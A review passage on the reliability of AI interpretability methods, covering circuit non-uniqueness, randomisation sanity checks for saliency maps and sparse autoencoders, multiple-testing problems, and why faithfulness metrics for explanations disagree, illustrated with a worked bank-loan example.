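One reply is to ask a question that has only one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a network that copies its input X to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B each reproduce the network's output for every X, and they are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit does not help. But if A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B outputs 0, which rules that circuit out. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit that contains both.

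This works because the example is small enough to see which test to run. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, and the 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed tests of this kind. We can avoid the problem by asking a narrower question, such as how much the output changes if we set A to 0. That question has one answer, while the question of whether A is where the network computes this may not.

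Another reply is to restrict the models or explanations. Sutter and colleagues' result does not hold if the map has to be linear, and SHAP similarly becomes informative for trees with a maximum depth. The conclusion then depends on whether the restriction is justified. A linear map may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow instead.

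Some researchers would rather build models that people can interpret from the start. Günther and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who called in 2019 for an end to post-hoc explanations because they are often wrong. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features fail even for some very simple functions, but scores for groups of features can succeed. It proposes a network that produces group scores as part of its prediction. But choosing a type of model considered interpretable is not enough, since SHAP was uninformative even for additive models when their parts were too complex.

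The most permissive reply is to judge explanations by how useful they are. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and this causes no difficulty. They also cite a dispute about a method that searches for an algorithm's steps inside a network. Critics said the method's interventions could activate pathways that the network does not normally use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) answers that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions by the critics' definition. According to Méloux and colleagues, the paper also argues that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control the model.

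The comparison with physics is limited because the two formulations always give the same predictions, while two circuits that give the same outputs on all the inputs tested so far may differ on new ones. An explanation chosen for its usefulness therefore needs testing in the conditions where people will use it.

### How often the bad cases occur

The theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not how often trained models produce them. Measuring that requires experiments, and the first ones suggest that bad cases are not rare. When Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on eight datasets, the methods often performed close to random guessing.

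*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The rankings for two trained models can therefore differ even though each is faithful to its own model. For example, retraining alone could change the main reason a bank gives an applicant for refusal.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons usually made a model give the intermediate answer, "Simba", instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it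 alone.

This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. He looked for alternatives only among the 12 neurons, so the other 11 cases may have alternatives elsewhere in the network.

Any such count also depends on what researchers treat as a different circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts two circuits as different if both preserve the model's accuracy within a set tolerance and they share few connections, so a looser tolerance will tend to produce more alternatives. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from two versions of a 416-million-parameter model. The circuits overlapped heavily when they compared the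 ten top-scoring attention heads (components that move information between words) and broke ties by a fixed rule. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random, and was low when they compared connections instead of heads.

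## Falsifiable claims and tests against randomised models

If a network contains thousands of circuits that fit the evidence, a researcher who expects a particular one will probably find it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that work on explaining neural networks had relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. Researchers rarely made falsifiable claims, which specify in advance a result that would show them to be wrong.

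Leavitt and Morcos use the bell curve to show how intuition can fail. In one dimension, most values drawn from a bell curve lie near the middle. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of them lie in a thin shell around the middle, at a distance of about 32 times the spread in any single dimension. Neural network layers often have thousands of dimensions, so a two-dimensional sketch of them can mislead in the same way.

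Pictures meant to show what a neuron detects have a similar problem. A common technique generates the image that activates a neuron most strongly, but this image can look nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random static but the technique produces a plain grey square.

They also criticise researchers for describing a feature of a network without checking whether it affects the network's performance. In 2017, a team at OpenAI found a single neuron in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest later disabled this "sentiment neuron", and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

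### Turning a slogan into a prediction

Leavitt and Morcos show what a better claim looks like by rewriting a vague one three times. The vague claim is about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves.

| Strength | Hypothesis | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of what networks do. | Nothing testable |
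| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks will contain selective neurons. | An observation that could fail to appear |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, disabling selective neurons will lower accuracy. | A causal claim and an intervention |
| Strong | Disabling curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, disabling those patterns will do more damage. | The size of the effect, the inputs affected and a rival explanation |

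No experiment could contradict the very weak version, because nobody has said what "foundation" means. The weak version can be falsified, but it is too easy to confirm because a large network will contain some selective neurons by chance, and these may do nothing useful.

The average version requires an experiment on the network, but disabling almost any working part could lower accuracy, so a drop would not show that selectivity was the reason. The strong version therefore predicts that disabling the most selective neurons will do the most damage, and that the damage will affect round objects. It also includes a prediction for the rival explanation, so one set of experiments can favour either.

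Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version separates what is necessary from what is sufficient, but both of its experiments remove activity from the network. As they explain elsewhere in the paper, disabling a neuron cannot show that its selectivity is sufficient. It can also give misleading results about necessity, since other neurons may compensate for its loss.

An earlier study by the same researchers avoided these problems by penalising networks during training for having neurons that responded mainly to one class of image. Networks with much less of this selectivity still worked well, and some became more accurate. This is stronger evidence than disabling neurons after training, because the networks could learn another solution.

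### Randomising the network

Explanation methods can face the same kind of test. If a saliency map describes a model, replacing the model with a different one should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with two experiments on image classifiers:

- **Random weights.** They computed saliency maps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each step they computed the maps again.
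- **Random labels.** They trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise which label went with which image. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

One of their main measures of similarity was the Spearman rank correlation. It ranks the parts of the input by importance in each map and compares the ranks. Without ties, the formula is:

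ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of parts and d is the difference between a part's two ranks. Suppose a method ranks the refused loan applicant's features as balance, income, age before randomisation and as income, balance, age after it. The differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings of many pixels give about 0.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test because randomising the network's upper layers barely changed their maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser heatmap from a late layer, passed.

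The team also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines places where brightness changes sharply. An edge detector uses no information about the network or its training, yet many saliency maps closely resembled its output. Leavitt and Morcos point out that people's eyes are also drawn to edges. A map that traces edges will therefore look sensible whatever the network is doing.

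Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some failures on the randomisation test come from the choice of task and not from the explanation method. A picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, has little to highlight except the digit, so accurate maps for two very different networks could look alike.

Binder and colleagues (2023) identified two more problems. When a tester randomises only the upper layers, the lower layers still produce the same activity, and the most active parts tend to keep a strong influence on the output. Even accurate maps should therefore stay somewhat similar after this randomisation. They also showed that uninformative maps made of unrelated pixel values do well on the test, because they have no pattern that could persist.

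*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2024) proposes two fixes for the randomisation test. One averages each map over several slightly altered copies of the input to reduce the effect of noise. The other drops the comparison of maps and measures how much more disordered a map becomes after the model is completely randomised.

No such repair can turn this into a test of correctness, because passing shows only that an explanation depends on the model. Suppose a method works out the correct ranking of features and then reports it upside down. Reversing both the original ranking and the one after randomisation leaves every d² unchanged, and therefore ρ as well. The method would pass as well as the correct one, even though it would show every applicant the least important factor as the most important.

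### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about language, so an SAE cannot find learned concepts in it.

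The SAE features were scored with automated interpretability, a common method that uses a language model in place of human judges. The language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes the feature. A language model then uses the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activate the feature, which is easy if the description is good.

In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The results overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control, a trained model received a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent meaning. Its features scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring method can detect a complete failure.

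One reply is that the scores were similar because some features are very easy to describe. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the first version of the paper, a commenter noted that random networks still produce features that respond to a single word. The description "activates on this word" is nearly always right for such features. The discussion also includes a passage from Anthropic's 2023 work on SAEs that describes the same control on a small one-layer model. Anthropic's researchers could interpret the random network's single-word features but could make little sense of the others.

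Heap and colleagues report measurements that support this explanation. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while in the random models they stayed narrow. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model matched their descriptions well even though they responded to many different words. In the random versions, features that responded to a wider range of words usually matched their descriptions less well. An average score does not show this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found something in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing there.

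*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction and uses these directions to rebuild the model's activity. The team tested three restricted versions: one with a random decoder that could not learn, one with a random encoder, and one whose decoder could move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

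The table shows results for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Version | Rebuilding activity | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

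The first score is the share of variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces. The second is how accurately the single best feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing would score 0.50. For the third, the team swapped feature values to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. This score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

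Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs. They cite scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, using the best restricted version for each measure. The 0.69 comes from the random decoder and the 0.73 from the decoder kept near its random start, and neither version does as well on both detection and editing.

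The version that performed best overall is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction this restricted has almost no chance of being able to point exactly at a given real feature. It can still point partly towards one:

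d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here r is the random starting direction, u is any direction at right angles to it, and r, u and the resulting direction all have length 1. If training aligns u with a real feature, the result has a similarity of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restricted decoder could therefore still learn a lot, so the fully random decoder is the stricter comparison.

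The team also ran statistical tests across three layers from two language models, using three training runs of each version. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons for rebuilding activity, in 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing. If training made no difference, only one or two in each set of 30 would be significant by chance. Training therefore improves SAEs, but often only slightly on the measures researchers use to argue that the features are meaningful.

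Some of the near ties also come from weak measures. In a later layer of the same model, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 for editing and the restricted versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to make the change but leave everything else alone. None of the SAEs worked well for editing in that layer, so their similar scores are not evidence that random features are as good as learned ones.

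A test on artificial data helps explain how an SAE can rebuild activity well with the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. One popular type of SAE reproduced about 67% of the variation but closely matched only 3 of the features. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When the team made some features much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%.

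Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE also train the three restricted versions and report the gap between these and the new SAE on each measure.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

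An analysis that tests 1,000 locations with no real effect at a 5% significance threshold will flag about 50 of them by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005% for each location. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same weakness. It describes an analysis of BERT, an early language model, with completely random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, various patterns of activity in this network appeared to track whether a review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove these results.

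A correction does not help when a random network produces a strong result. Researchers often study a network by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal activity, and they often compare its accuracy with guessing. But a probe may also do much better than guessing on a random network, because some information about the input words survives the random layers.

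The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. Researchers run the same analysis on B random networks and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

It reports three experiments that each used 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks.
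- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Probes had to identify nouns, verbs and so on. Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Geography in a small Pythia model.** Probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

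A review that contains the word "terrible" is usually negative, and a probe can pick this up from a random network. Because the probe did no better on the trained BERT, the sentiment result provides no evidence that BERT learned anything more sophisticated, but it does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

The choice of random network also determines what a test can show. In the geography experiment, the random networks kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison measured only what the later layers added. Randomising the word vectors as well would have made the trained model look better by comparison.

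For a single test, 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, so the method needs little compute, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes. But a researcher who tests all twelve layers of BERT and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. The 100 used in the paper's experiments could not produce a p-value that low.

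Random baselines are only part of what the paper recommends. It treats an explanation as an estimate, which researchers infer from limited data and which can be wrong. They should therefore state which questions the explanation has to answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. The average error of an explanation e is then:

L(e) = E[D(true answer, answer according to e)]

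The average covers the chosen questions, and D measures the difference between the two answers. Suppose a bank explains that an applicant's score rises by 0.02 for every extra $1,000 in her balance. She scored 0.35 with $4,000, so the explanation predicts 0.37 with $5,000. If the model actually gives 0.36, the error for that question is 0.01. The bank can repeat this for other balances and report the average error and how much the errors vary.

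This makes it possible to say how good an explanation is, but the bank still chooses the questions and could choose only balances where the explanation works. The paper says researchers must report their choices so that readers can judge them, but researchers could still try several sets of questions and report the one that makes the explanation look best.

Preregistration addresses this problem. Researchers publish their hypothesis, data and planned analysis before they see the results, so readers can tell which decisions came before the results. Psychology adopted the practice after many well-known findings failed to replicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions it only briefly, but the case for it is strong in research on circuits. Researchers can choose among the many circuits that fit a small network, and among the cutoffs and similarity measures used to compare them.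 Preregistration requires them to make these choices before they know which ones give the most striking result.

Preregistration would not improve a poor test, and it suits some research more than others. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. A researcher could explore one network freely and then preregister a prediction about another. This would often be practical, since running a new experiment on a network is usually much cheaper than recruiting new participants for a psychology study.

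### How four kinds of method measure up

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assesses four kinds of method against three scientific standards. It calls a claim falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, a method reproducible if it finds the same mechanisms in repeated runs and after small changes, and a method predictive if it can be used to anticipate failures not yet observed.

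A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as signs of joint damage in an X-ray, and then bases its decision on those predictions. Attention weights measure how strongly a language model draws on each word as it processes another, and people sometimes take them to show which words mattered.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
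| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These verdicts come from argument and earlier studies, not from a new experiment. The best-supported verdict is that SAEs are not reproducible. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which an SAE feature for refusing harmful requests, found using chat data, did not carry over when the researchers used ordinary web text. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that even SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Some evidence suggests that SAEs from different models share broad concepts, so the verdict applies better to individual features than to the broad concepts they represent.

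The verdict that concept bottleneck models are falsifiable also makes sense, since anyone can change a concept and see whether the decision changes. In a study of knee X-rays, performance improved considerably when experts corrected the concepts. But this also counts in favour of saying that the models allow prediction, because researchers can work out in advance from the model's structure what a correction should do. The "no" on prediction is defensible only under Lee and colleagues' narrower definition, which concerns unknown failures, and they give little argument for it.

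The verdict that attention is not falsifiable is the hardest to defend. Someone who claims that a model refused a loan because it attended to the word "unemployed" can reduce that attention weight and see whether the decision changes. The claim may well fail this test, so it is falsifiable. Leavitt and Morcos's four hypotheses show that falsifiability depends on what a researcher claims, since researchers can use the same method to make both vague and precise claims.

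Probing gets the only "yes" for reproducibility, again with little argument. Repeated probes do tend to give similar accuracy, but this is not enough. In the experiments on BERT, probes reproducibly detected sentiment in random networks that had learned nothing.

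## Faithfulness metrics and why they disagree

A method that ranked features in reverse order of importance could still pass a randomisation test. To check whether the top-ranked features affect the model's score, researchers usually remove features from the input and measure how the score changes. If a bank refused an applicant mainly because of a missed payment, deleting it from her record should lower her refusal score.

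A model needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing its value with another, such as zero, an average or random noise. Metrics differ in the replacement they use and in other details, so two of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### How removal-based metrics work

Suppose a bank's model computes a refusal score from three warning signs, each recorded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. They are a missed card payment (x₁), a missed loan payment (x₂) and a short credit history (x₃):

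s(x) = 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₃

Missing both payments is no worse than missing one. An applicant with all three signs scores 0.9. Removing a sign means setting its value to 0.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare the main metrics for this kind of test. Two of the simplest apply to an explanation that picks out a set of features, R:

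sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only the chosen features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when those features are removed. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Features chosen | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
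|---|---|---|
| Missed card payment | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Short history | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Both missed payments | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Missed card payment and short history | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

The explanation that lists only the missed card payment is better on sufficiency than the one that lists only the short history, but worse on comprehensiveness. The missed card payment alone produces most of the score, yet removing it changes nothing because the missed loan payment has the same effect. The two explanations with two features also rank in opposite orders on the two metrics.

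Deletion and insertion curves test a ranking of all the features. For deletion, a tester starts with the full input, removes the top-ranked feature, then the next, and records the score at each step. For insertion, the tester starts with everything removed and restores features in the same order. The average height of each curve is:

deletion = (1/(d + 1)) · Σ s(x with the top k features removed), for k = 0 to d

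insertion = (1/(d + 1)) · Σ s(x with only the top k features kept), for k = 0 to d

A good ranking should make the score fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. A related metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop from the original score during deletion. Since the two missed payments are interchangeable, the loan example has only three different rankings:

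| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, loan, history | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.525 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.525 |
| Card, history, loan | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6 |
| History, card, loan | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.525 | 0, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.525 |

The second ranking is the best on insertion and the worst on deletion.

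Infidelity uses the attribution scores themselves. If a feature has a share of 0.3, removing it should lower the model's score by 0.3. Infidelity is the average squared error of such predictions:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attribution scores, I is the change made to the input, and φ·I is the predicted drop. When SHAP compares the applicant with one who has no warning signs, it gives each of the three signs 0.3. Another attribution could give 0.3 to the short history and nothing to the missed payments. If the tester removes one sign at a time, SHAP has an infidelity of 0.06 and the other attribution has a perfect 0. If the tester removes two at a time, SHAP still scores 0.06, but the other attribution scores 0.12. Which explanation scores better on this metric therefore depends on how many features the tester removes at a time.

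Researchers score circuits in a similar way, by disabling a network's components instead of removing input features.

### What goes wrong when features are removed

Redundancy can hide a feature's importance. Removing either missed payment alone has no effect, so a test that removes one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters, although together they contribute 0.6 of the 0.9. Neighbouring pixels in an image often duplicate each other in the same way.

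Removal can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. An image classifier was probably never trained on photographs with hundreds of scattered black pixels, and a lending model was never trained on an applicant aged zero. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* that a model's predictions on such inputs may be highly uncertain or even random. The score may then fall because the input is unusual, not because an important feature was removed.

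The replacement value affects the result too. Suppose an applicant's balance of $4,000 counted against her. Replacing it with the average customer's balance lowers her refusal score, so it looks like a reason for the refusal. But replacing it with zero raises the score, so the same balance looks like a point in her favour. Even the original deletion and insertion tests for images used different replacements, with deletion setting pixels to zero and insertion starting from a blurred copy.

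In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried to choose replacements systematically for models that read scanned documents. They tested several candidate replacements for each type of input by replacing between 10% and 80% of the input at random, and chose the one that caused the smallest average fall in the model's performance. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any extra fall probably comes from making the input unnatural. But a replacement that left some information in place would also cause a smaller fall, so this procedure would favour it.

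In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative value, and trained a new network on the altered images. This retraining means that the altered test images resemble the new network's training data. If the method had found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

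The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment from income alone, and an attribution correctly gives income all the weight. After ROAR removes income, the retrained model may learn to use the account balance instead and be almost as accurate. The attribution would then get a poor score even though it was faithful to the original model. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information remains in the data, which may not show what the original model used.

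Retraining may also change which methods score well. Hooker and colleagues, who retrained the model, found that combining the heatmaps from several noisy copies of an image could improve the results. Klein and colleagues tested this kind of averaging with metrics that don't retrain the model and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness.

### What large comparisons found

Klein and colleagues built LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly) and three measure complexity (whether importance is spread over many features). LATEC covers images, 3D scans and point clouds (objects represented as points in space), with three datasets and three model types for each. The team computed 326,790 saliency maps and 378,000 scores.

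The faithfulness metrics often disagreed. One example is their ranking of occlusion, a method that covers one patch of an image at a time and records how far the output falls. Among the 17 methods tested on images, occlusion came second on faithfulness correlation, which compares the attributions of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. It came third on region perturbation, which removes whole regions, but fifteenth on deletion and sixteenth on pixel flipping, both of which remove small groups of pixels in order of importance.

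To measure disagreement overall, the team tested whether the ranks the metrics gave a method varied significantly less than random ranks would. For Occlusion and three other methods, the ranks did so in only about 27% of cases. The metrics agreed much more about some other methods, including Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the shares from samples. On images, most faithfulness metrics ranked it near the bottom.

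On the 3D scans, a method's faithfulness rank varied across metrics with an average standard deviation of 3.1 to 3.6 places, depending on the type of model. Random ranks would give roughly 4 to 5, so the metrics agreed only somewhat more than they would by chance.

Faithfulness metrics disagree partly because some closely resemble the methods they score. Occlusion, an explanation method, and region perturbation, a metric, both replace patches of an image and record the change in output. If the patches match, the metric carries out the same operation as the method. Occlusion does worse on metrics that remove finer details because it cannot distinguish between pixels in the same patch.

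*DocXEval* found more agreement. Saifullah and colleagues applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods, using four models and eight datasets of documents such as receipts, forms and letters. They calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each pair of metrics (1 for identical rankings of the methods, about 0 for unrelated ones).

| Faithfulness metric | Agreement with the others |
|---|---|
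| AOPC, area between deletion curves, a curve-based version of sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimation | Strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-N | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimation |
| Monotonicity | None |
| Infidelity with random noise | None |

Monotonicity gives a score of 1 if the model's output never falls as features are restored from least to most important, and 0 otherwise. Even a tiny dip results in a 0, and most explanations scored 0. Infidelity with random noise gave almost all the methods nearly identical scores. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unsuitable for their setting.

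Sensitivity-N uses the same squared-error formula as infidelity, but it removes random groups of features instead of adding noise. It also scored whole words and image patches, while the noise version worked on the raw inputs. The formula alone therefore does not explain why the noise version failed, and the way the team applied it probably mattered more.

The strong agreement between the other metrics may come partly from their shared calculations and settings. The area between deletion curves comes from the same calculation as AOPC, so the two are bound to be related. Nearly all the metrics also removed the same words and image patches and used the same replacement values. In LATEC, different metrics replaced pixels with black, an average colour, random values or a blur, and the regions they removed ranged from small groups of pixels to large segments. Some of the disagreement in LATEC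 may therefore come from these settings and not from the definitions of the metrics.

Using the same settings throughout also favours methods that resemble the metrics. Faithfulness estimation removes each word or patch separately and checks whether the change in output matches its attribution. Feature ablation, one of the 13 methods, calculates its attributions from almost exactly the same changes in output. Occlusion does this with groups of neighbouring words or overlapping patches. Both did far better than most other methods on this metric. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that Occlusion was the most faithful method overall, but this result partly reflects its similarity to the metrics.

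Saifullah and colleagues tested explanation methods on a model that sorts scanned documents into 16 types using their text, layout and image. For the three best methods, they looked at the top 10% of features in each explanation. Image patches made up 83% of these features according to the model's attention weights, 59% according to Occlusion and 18% according to Integrated Gradients. A developer deciding whether the model needs the image would get a different answer from each method, and would need a reliable metric to choose between them.

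### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers call the testing of metrics meta-evaluation. The simplest test is whether metrics agree, which both of these comparisons checked, but it assumes that the metrics are meant to measure the same thing and do not share a fault. For example, LATEC's three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but they rated compact heatmaps, such as those from Grad-CAM, as more complex than speckled ones. All three treat each pixel separately, so they count a solid patch as many important features, although a person would see one simple shape. Klein and colleagues advise caution in using these scores.

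Agreement between similar metrics is also weak evidence. Klein and colleagues found that pixel flipping, insertion and deletion tended to give similar rankings, as expected, since all three change a few pixels at a time. ROAD, which is designed to make altered images more natural, gave noticeably different rankings from pixel flipping and deletion. A study that uses several similar metrics may therefore appear to have confirmed its result several times when it has mostly repeated one test.

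Other tests examine one metric at a time. Chan and colleagues (2022), cited by Shanklin and colleagues, checked how often each metric scores faithful explanations above random ones. A metric that fails this test is probably useless, but one that passes may still not distinguish a good explanation from a slightly better one. Researchers must also assume that some explanations are faithful before they have a trusted way to measure faithfulness.

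A tester can also deliberately damage an explanation, for instance by swapping its most and least important features, and check that its faithfulness score gets worse. The tester does not need to know the correct explanation, but must still assume that the original was better than the damaged version. If the original was wrong, the swap could improve it.

Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for saliency maps and found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of faithfulness. Some of the metrics may be faulty, or each may correctly measure something different.

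### The three choices behind a metric

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement comes from people defining faithfulness in different ways. They show that eight existing metrics follow the same formula:

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score. Whoever designs a metric has to make three choices:

- **Comparisons (ν):** which altered inputs to compare with the original;
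- **Assessment rule (ℓ):** what counts as a good result in each comparison;
- **Aggregation (A):** how to combine the results into one number.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the chosen features | A larger drop is better | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the chosen features | A smaller drop is better | Only one comparison |
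| AOPC | The input without the top k features, for several values of k | A larger drop is better | Average |
| Insertion | The input with only the top k features restored, for several values of k | A higher score is better | Average |
| Infidelity | Inputs altered in a chosen way | A smaller squared error in the predicted drop is better | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without random groups of features | The predicted drop should follow the actual drop | Correlation |

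The formula covers metrics for feature attributions and selected sets of features, as long as the model stays fixed. It does not cover ROAR, which trains a new model.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation of the same decision first. In their example, a model with four features gives a score of 20, which falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 depending on which feature is removed. An attribution with these four values has a perfect infidelity of 0, but its top two features do worse than those of two other attributions on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

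### Incomplete definitions or bad measurements

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why faithfulness metrics disagree. People may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, share a general idea but fill in its details differently, or want to measure exactly the same thing but use instruments with different errors. These reasons can occur together, but Shanklin and colleagues think differences in the details best explain the disagreement among the metrics they studied.

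They argue that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and the explanations they consider leave the claim unclear. If a bank highlights "missed card payment", the highlight could mean that this sign was enough for a high score or that the score would have been lower without it. In the example above, only the first is true. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree because they test these two different claims, so measuring them more precisely would not make them agree.

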